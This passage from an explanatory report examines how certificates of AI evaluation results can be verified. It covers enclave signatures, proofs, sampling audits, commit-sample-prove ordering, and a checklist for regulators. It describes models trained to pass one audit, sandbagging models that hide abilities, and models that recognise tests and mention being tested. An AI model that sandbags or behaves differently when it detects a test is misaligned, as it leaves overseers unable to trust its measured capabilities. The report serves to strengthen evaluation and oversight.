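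If the developer replaced only 1% of answers, 60 checks would have just a 45% chance of including a replaced one, and the auditor would need about 300 for a 95% chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of answers replaced and hardly on the size of the service. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 exact re-runs would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are.

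The costs below come from models of different sizes, so they are only a rough guide:

| Method | Cost of checking one answer | Whom or what the user trusts | Chance of catching a 5% swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave signature | 3 cents for 500 tokens in the prototype; about a fifth extra or less on a GPU | The chip maker, the enclave's software and whoever guards the machine | Nearly 100% for users who check every signature |
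| Full proof on challenge | About 6 cents of GPU time for up to 4,096 tokens, at Solberg's speed | The proof system, its circuit and the receipts | 95% with 60 random challenges |
| Recomputation | Less than generating the answer | Whoever holds the weights | 95% with 60 checks and exact re-runs of the alarms |
| Text test | Under 0.1 cents, plus a few GPU-minutes per audit | The tester | 0% to 96% with 200 requests |

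Random checks work only if the swaps are random too. A developer could remove the safety filter for one large customer and still pass every audit of other accounts. If the filter runs inside the enclave, signatures are better for catching this, because each customer can check their own answers.

### What developers have built so far

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which model version is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof also helps the developer detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic had by then committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign outputs to make them "attributable to a specific set of model weights".

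Anthropic reports in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that the prototype runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from particular weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one very rare, harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it considers proofs only one of several ways to get high assurance. The update gives no error rates and announces no signatures for customers, so for now the check does more to protect Anthropic than to inform outsiders. FlashProve, released the next month, includes code that outsiders can try, but only on short texts.

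Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a precedent for letting anyone inspect the exact software environment on a server. To match such a service to a certificate, a customer has to check that the published measurement includes the model's weights, because the same server software can load a different model.

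## What a valid certificate does not show

Suppose the proof is valid, nobody broke into the enclave, the auditor was honest, the run register lists a single run, and customers get the certified model. The regulator then knows that the model solved 112 of the 300 items under the sealed plan. The model may still be able to help someone make a pathogen, which is the risk the regulator wants to assess.

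### A model built to pass one test

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, trained models that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Each item had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. No cryptographic check would have caught this, because the models did score over 99% in the audit.

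The main example is an insurer that wants to deny as many claims as possible but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer uses a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases through a series of tests, such as whether the claim is above $4,000. Suppose the audit data includes a valid claim for $5,000. The insurer puts it in the training data with the correct answer, "approve", and adds invented claims for $4,999 and $5,001 with the answer "deny". The trained tree approves the $5,000 claim and denies its neighbours. Real claims have many features, such as the customer's age, so the insurer adds two neighbours for each feature. If the insurer does this for every audit case, the tree gets the whole audit right and denies nearly all other claims.

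The insurer trained the tree correctly on dishonest data, so a proof of correct training would also be valid. Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't help much either, because the insurer can add extra copies of the audit cases until the two sets pass common statistical tests. The researchers used a similar method to produce models that treated men and women alike in a fairness audit and almost completely differently on other data.

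The evidence for neural networks is weaker. In ten runs on US employment data, networks averaged 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on other data. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and didn't test a language model. But a language model can memorize 300 questions, so it is probably vulnerable to the same manipulation. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would want a low score and could train the model to answer the 300 known questions wrongly while keeping the rest of its knowledge about pathogens.

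Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable, though they don't dispute the cryptography. These schemes are vulnerable because they prove a result for one fixed dataset, which the developer may know in advance or even supply. The evaluation proofs by South and colleagues appear to have the same weakness, since they treat the test data as public.

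### Commit to the model, then draw the items

The attack fails if the developer has to fix the model before it can learn the items. The researchers call their template commit-sample-prove: the developer commits to the model, the auditor draws a fresh random sample, and the developer proves the result on that sample. A sealed plan adds a step at the start:

1. The evaluator seals the plan, including the pool of 2,000 items, and publishes the root.
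2. The developer commits to the weights, the inference code and everything else that affects the answers.
3. The beacon publishes its value, which selects 300 items from the pool.
4. The model answers the items, and the certificate ties the score to both commitments.

If steps 2 and 3 happen in reverse order and the developer sees the selection, it can fit the model to the 300 items. If the evaluator seals the plan after trying out the model, it can choose items that favor the result it wants. If the whole pool has leaked, the random draw gives no protection, because a developer can train on 2,000 items almost as easily as on 300.

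Luck and colleagues note that a 2022 scheme by Daniel Kang and three colleagues already used this order and added a financial penalty. The developer commits to the model, the client commits to the test, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the test, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

A definition of security that covers fresh data was missing. Luck and colleagues require four things of an audit. In this table, "the property" means something that holds for all data of the same kind, not just the sample, such as an error rate below 5%.

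| Requirement | What the audit must guarantee |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A model that has the property passes, except with a small probability |
| Binding | The developer cannot change the model after committing to it |
| Zero knowledge | The audit reveals nothing about the model except that it has the property |
| Relaxed knowledge soundness | A model that doesn't even come close to having the property fails, except with a small probability |

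Soundness has to be "relaxed" because a sample never measures the whole population exactly. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t. The auditor draws n items, accepts the model if its error rate on them is at most t + δ, and can then conclude that the true error rate is at most t + 2δ. Apart from the tiny chance of a false proof, the probability of a wrong decision is at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²).

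With 10,000 items and δ = 0.02, this is 2 × e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%.

The same formula shows how little 300 items can establish. At the same risk, the score can differ from the true rate by

√(8/600) ≈ 0.115,

or 11.5 percentage points. A score of 112 out of 300 (37.3%) is then compatible with a true rate of almost 49%. That is a very cautious bound, but even the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 43%, which includes rates above the 40% danger mark. So a perfectly valid certificate for 112 correct answers is only weak evidence that the model is below the mark. The evaluator can get stronger evidence by using more items, or can write a lower mark into the plan to allow for chance.

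If the developer sees the test items during the audit, the evaluator can't use them again. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting fresh items each time, hiding the items with multi-party computation, or auditing the model continuously on users' queries. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* describes a system that takes the third approach, certifying fairness on the queries a service receives after launch. This approach suits fairness, which ordinary queries can measure, but it wouldn't suit a test for dangerous capabilities, because few customers ask how to make a pathogen. A double-blind enclave is better for that kind of test.

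The template doesn't fix certificates about training. For example, a developer might prove that it used a training method that limits how much the model reveals about any one person. The developer can still weaken one person's protection by adding many copies of that person's record, and the proof stays valid. The researchers suggest having each person sign their own record but leave the design of such a system to future work.

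### Items the model has seen before

An honest developer can also train on test items by accident. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of leaked test data. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaks in about half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that leaked items inflate scores more in larger models.

If questions from a test of dangerous capabilities accidentally leak into a model's training data, they usually raise its score, so the leak is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a danger. Leaks do more harm when a high score is the good result, as in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A certificate for such a test could be valid in every respect even if the score mostly reflected memorized answers.

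The best protection is to write new items after the developer has committed to the model. The training data then can't contain them, and the dates of the two commitments prove the order. The evaluator must seal the items before getting access to the model. This is slower than drawing items from an existing pool, but with a pool the regulator has to trust that the items stayed secret.

New items can still resemble old ones, for example if the evaluator adapts a textbook question. Someone should check for close matches, but typing a secret question into a search engine would reveal it to the search company. Searching a downloaded copy of the literature is safer.

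### A model that underperforms or recognises the test

A model may be able to solve an item and still give a wrong answer, perhaps because someone trained it to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers couldn't reliably identify such models. Training on a single correct demonstration did, however, restore the models' full performance.

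A model may hide its abilities during a test, so the sealed plan can include a second run after brief training on correct answers, and compare the higher of the two scores with the danger threshold. A higher score after training wouldn't prove that the model had been hiding anything, because training can improve an honest model too. This matters little to the regulator, since an attacker who can train the model will benefit either way. But the developer has to allow changes to a copy of its weights, and the method may fail on a model that resists the training.

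Keeping the items secret doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is taking a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and the frontier models did far better than chance. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. Given one transcript of each kind, they would rate the test transcript as more test-like about eight times out of ten.

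A model that recognises a test may answer differently, which makes a low score weaker evidence of what the model can do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation of its behaviour. The paper proposes an audit that produces a restricted claim instead of a bare score. In the running example, that claim might be "The model solved 112 of 300 exam-style questions, which it could probably recognise as a test."

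*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A sealed plan could let the auditor do the same by treating a low score as inconclusive if the model mentions being tested in more than, say, 5% of transcripts. This rule would miss a model that recognises the test without saying so. The paper also cites work in which researchers reduced test-aware behaviour by altering a model's internal activity. An evaluator could add such a run to the plan, but would need deeper access to the model than an ordinary test requires.

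### A weak test, faithfully carried out

The sealed plan in the example allows one attempt per item and no tools. An attacker has no such limits. Suppose the model always solves 76 of the items, always fails 152 and has an even chance on the other 72. With one attempt per item, it solves an average of

76 + 36 = 112.

With ten attempts per item, the model would solve nearly all of the 72 at least once, for a total of about 148, or 49%. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer benefits from all ten attempts. The certificate for 112 would be accurate but would badly understate what the attacker can get from the model.

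The number of attempts, the tools and the token limit are rarely dangerous to reveal, so the evaluator can publish that part of the plan with the score. A regulator can also set a minimum testing effort in advance, so that a developer can't look for the evaluator with the least demanding plan.

The items may also measure something other than what the certificate states. Three hundred short questions about pathogens test knowledge, but making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill, equipment and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. A model that scores 60% could be of little use to an attacker who has never worked in a laboratory, while one that scores 35% could be very good at fixing failed experiments, which the questions don't cover.

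The best available check is to give the questions to people whose abilities are already known. If experienced virologists average 70% and biology students 30%, the test at least separates experts from beginners, and an AI's score of 40% is informative. If the averages are 45% and 42%, the regulator learns very little from that score. The evaluator can publish these averages with the certificate without revealing anything about the questions. The certificate should also describe the test modestly, as "short-answer questions about pathogens" rather than "biological weapons risk".

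### What secrecy costs

When an evaluator publishes a test, other researchers can point out ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key and an arbitrary threshold for danger. A secret test gets little of this criticism. Few outsiders could have found the errors in FrontierMath, for example, and a certificate for a run on the original problems would have been valid even though some of the answers in the key were wrong.

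If the enclave releases only a score, the evaluator may know little more than the public. Suppose the model gives 121 correct answers, but the answer key is wrong for nine of them. The reported score is 112, and the danger goes unnoticed. Scoring programs make mistakes too. In the Cambridge enclave prototype, unreadable answers lowered the accuracy on exam questions, but someone who saw only the accuracy couldn't have known that.

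More output makes errors easier to find but also gives the evaluator's code more room to smuggle out the developer's secrets:

| What leaves the enclave | Most it could carry | Errors the evaluator could find |
|---|---|---|
| The score | About 8 bits | Almost none |
| The score and the numbers of refused, unreadable and cut-off answers | About 33 bits | A scoring program that can't read the answers, or a safeguard that blocks them |
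| Right or wrong for each item | 300 bits | Items that every model fails, perhaps because the key is wrong |
| Full transcripts | About a megabyte | All of these, plus misread answers and remarks about being tested |

A list of right and wrong results seems a good minimum for the evaluator to receive. The list is 38 bytes, far too small to hold any useful part of the weights, and after a few models have been tested, the evaluator can use it to see which items look suspicious. Counts of refused, unreadable and cut-off answers add only a few bytes. In the 2026 Gemini pilot, staff at the evaluator AVERI judged the outputs themselves, so they could notice faulty prompts and odd answers.

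### Finding the errors anyway

Experts with security clearance can review the items before the evaluator seals them. They should answer each item before seeing the answer key, because an expert who has read the official answer may accept it too easily. Suppose 30 of 300 items are faulty and each expert notices 70% of the faults. One expert would miss nine faulty items, while two working independently would together miss about three.

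Reviewing the whole pool of 2,000 items would take each expert about 330 hours at ten minutes an item. If that is too long, the experts can check a sample of the pool before sealing and then review the 300 selected items before the model runs. Reviewing those 300 would take each expert 50 hours. The plan has to include a rule for replacing a faulty item, such as using the next one in the order set by the beacon value. Each reviewer is also one more person who could leak the test.

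Some faults appear only during the run, and finding them requires someone to read the transcripts. Giving the transcripts to a single auditor limits their disclosure to one party. The 188 recorded failures contain about 376,000 tokens, or roughly 280,000 words, which would take about 19 hours to read. The auditor might also need a subject expert to tell a wrong answer from an error in the answer key.

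If the auditor finds a faulty answer key after the score is known, correcting it creates a new opportunity to choose the result. The plan should therefore specify how to correct the key. For instance, two experts could judge each disputed item without seeing the model's answer, and the auditor could publish both the original and corrected scores.

Publishing the harmless parts later lets outside critics examine them, but too late to affect the decision that the certificate supported. Only the experts will ever review the questions that have to stay secret.

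If there is money for only one of these remedies, it is best spent on the review before the run, because the evaluator can still fix the problems the experts find. For a score close to the danger threshold, the regulator should also insist that an auditor read the transcripts.

### Questions to put to a certificate

| Question | An answer that should worry the reader |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the model do, and under what conditions? | "The model is safe" |
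| Had the developer committed to the model before anyone drew the items? | The developer chose the final version afterwards |
| Who had seen the items by then? | The developer had, or nobody kept a list |
| How many plans and runs does the register contain for this family of models? | There is no register |
| Does the product use the tested weights, system prompt, tools and filter? | The certificate gives only a product name |
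| Could chance explain the distance between the score and the mark? | The score is 112, the mark is 120 and there were 300 items |
| Could the training data contain the items or close copies? | The items came from public sources, and nobody looked |
| How hard did the evaluator try to bring out the model's ability? | One attempt without tools, or "reasonable effort" |
| How often did the model refuse, or mention that it was taking a test? | Nobody counted |
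| How do experts and beginners score on the same items? | No person has taken the test |
| Which independent experts checked the items and the answer key? | Only the people who wrote them |
| Who has read the transcripts? | The program deleted them |
| Which parts of the plan are public, and when will others follow? | The evaluator will decide later |
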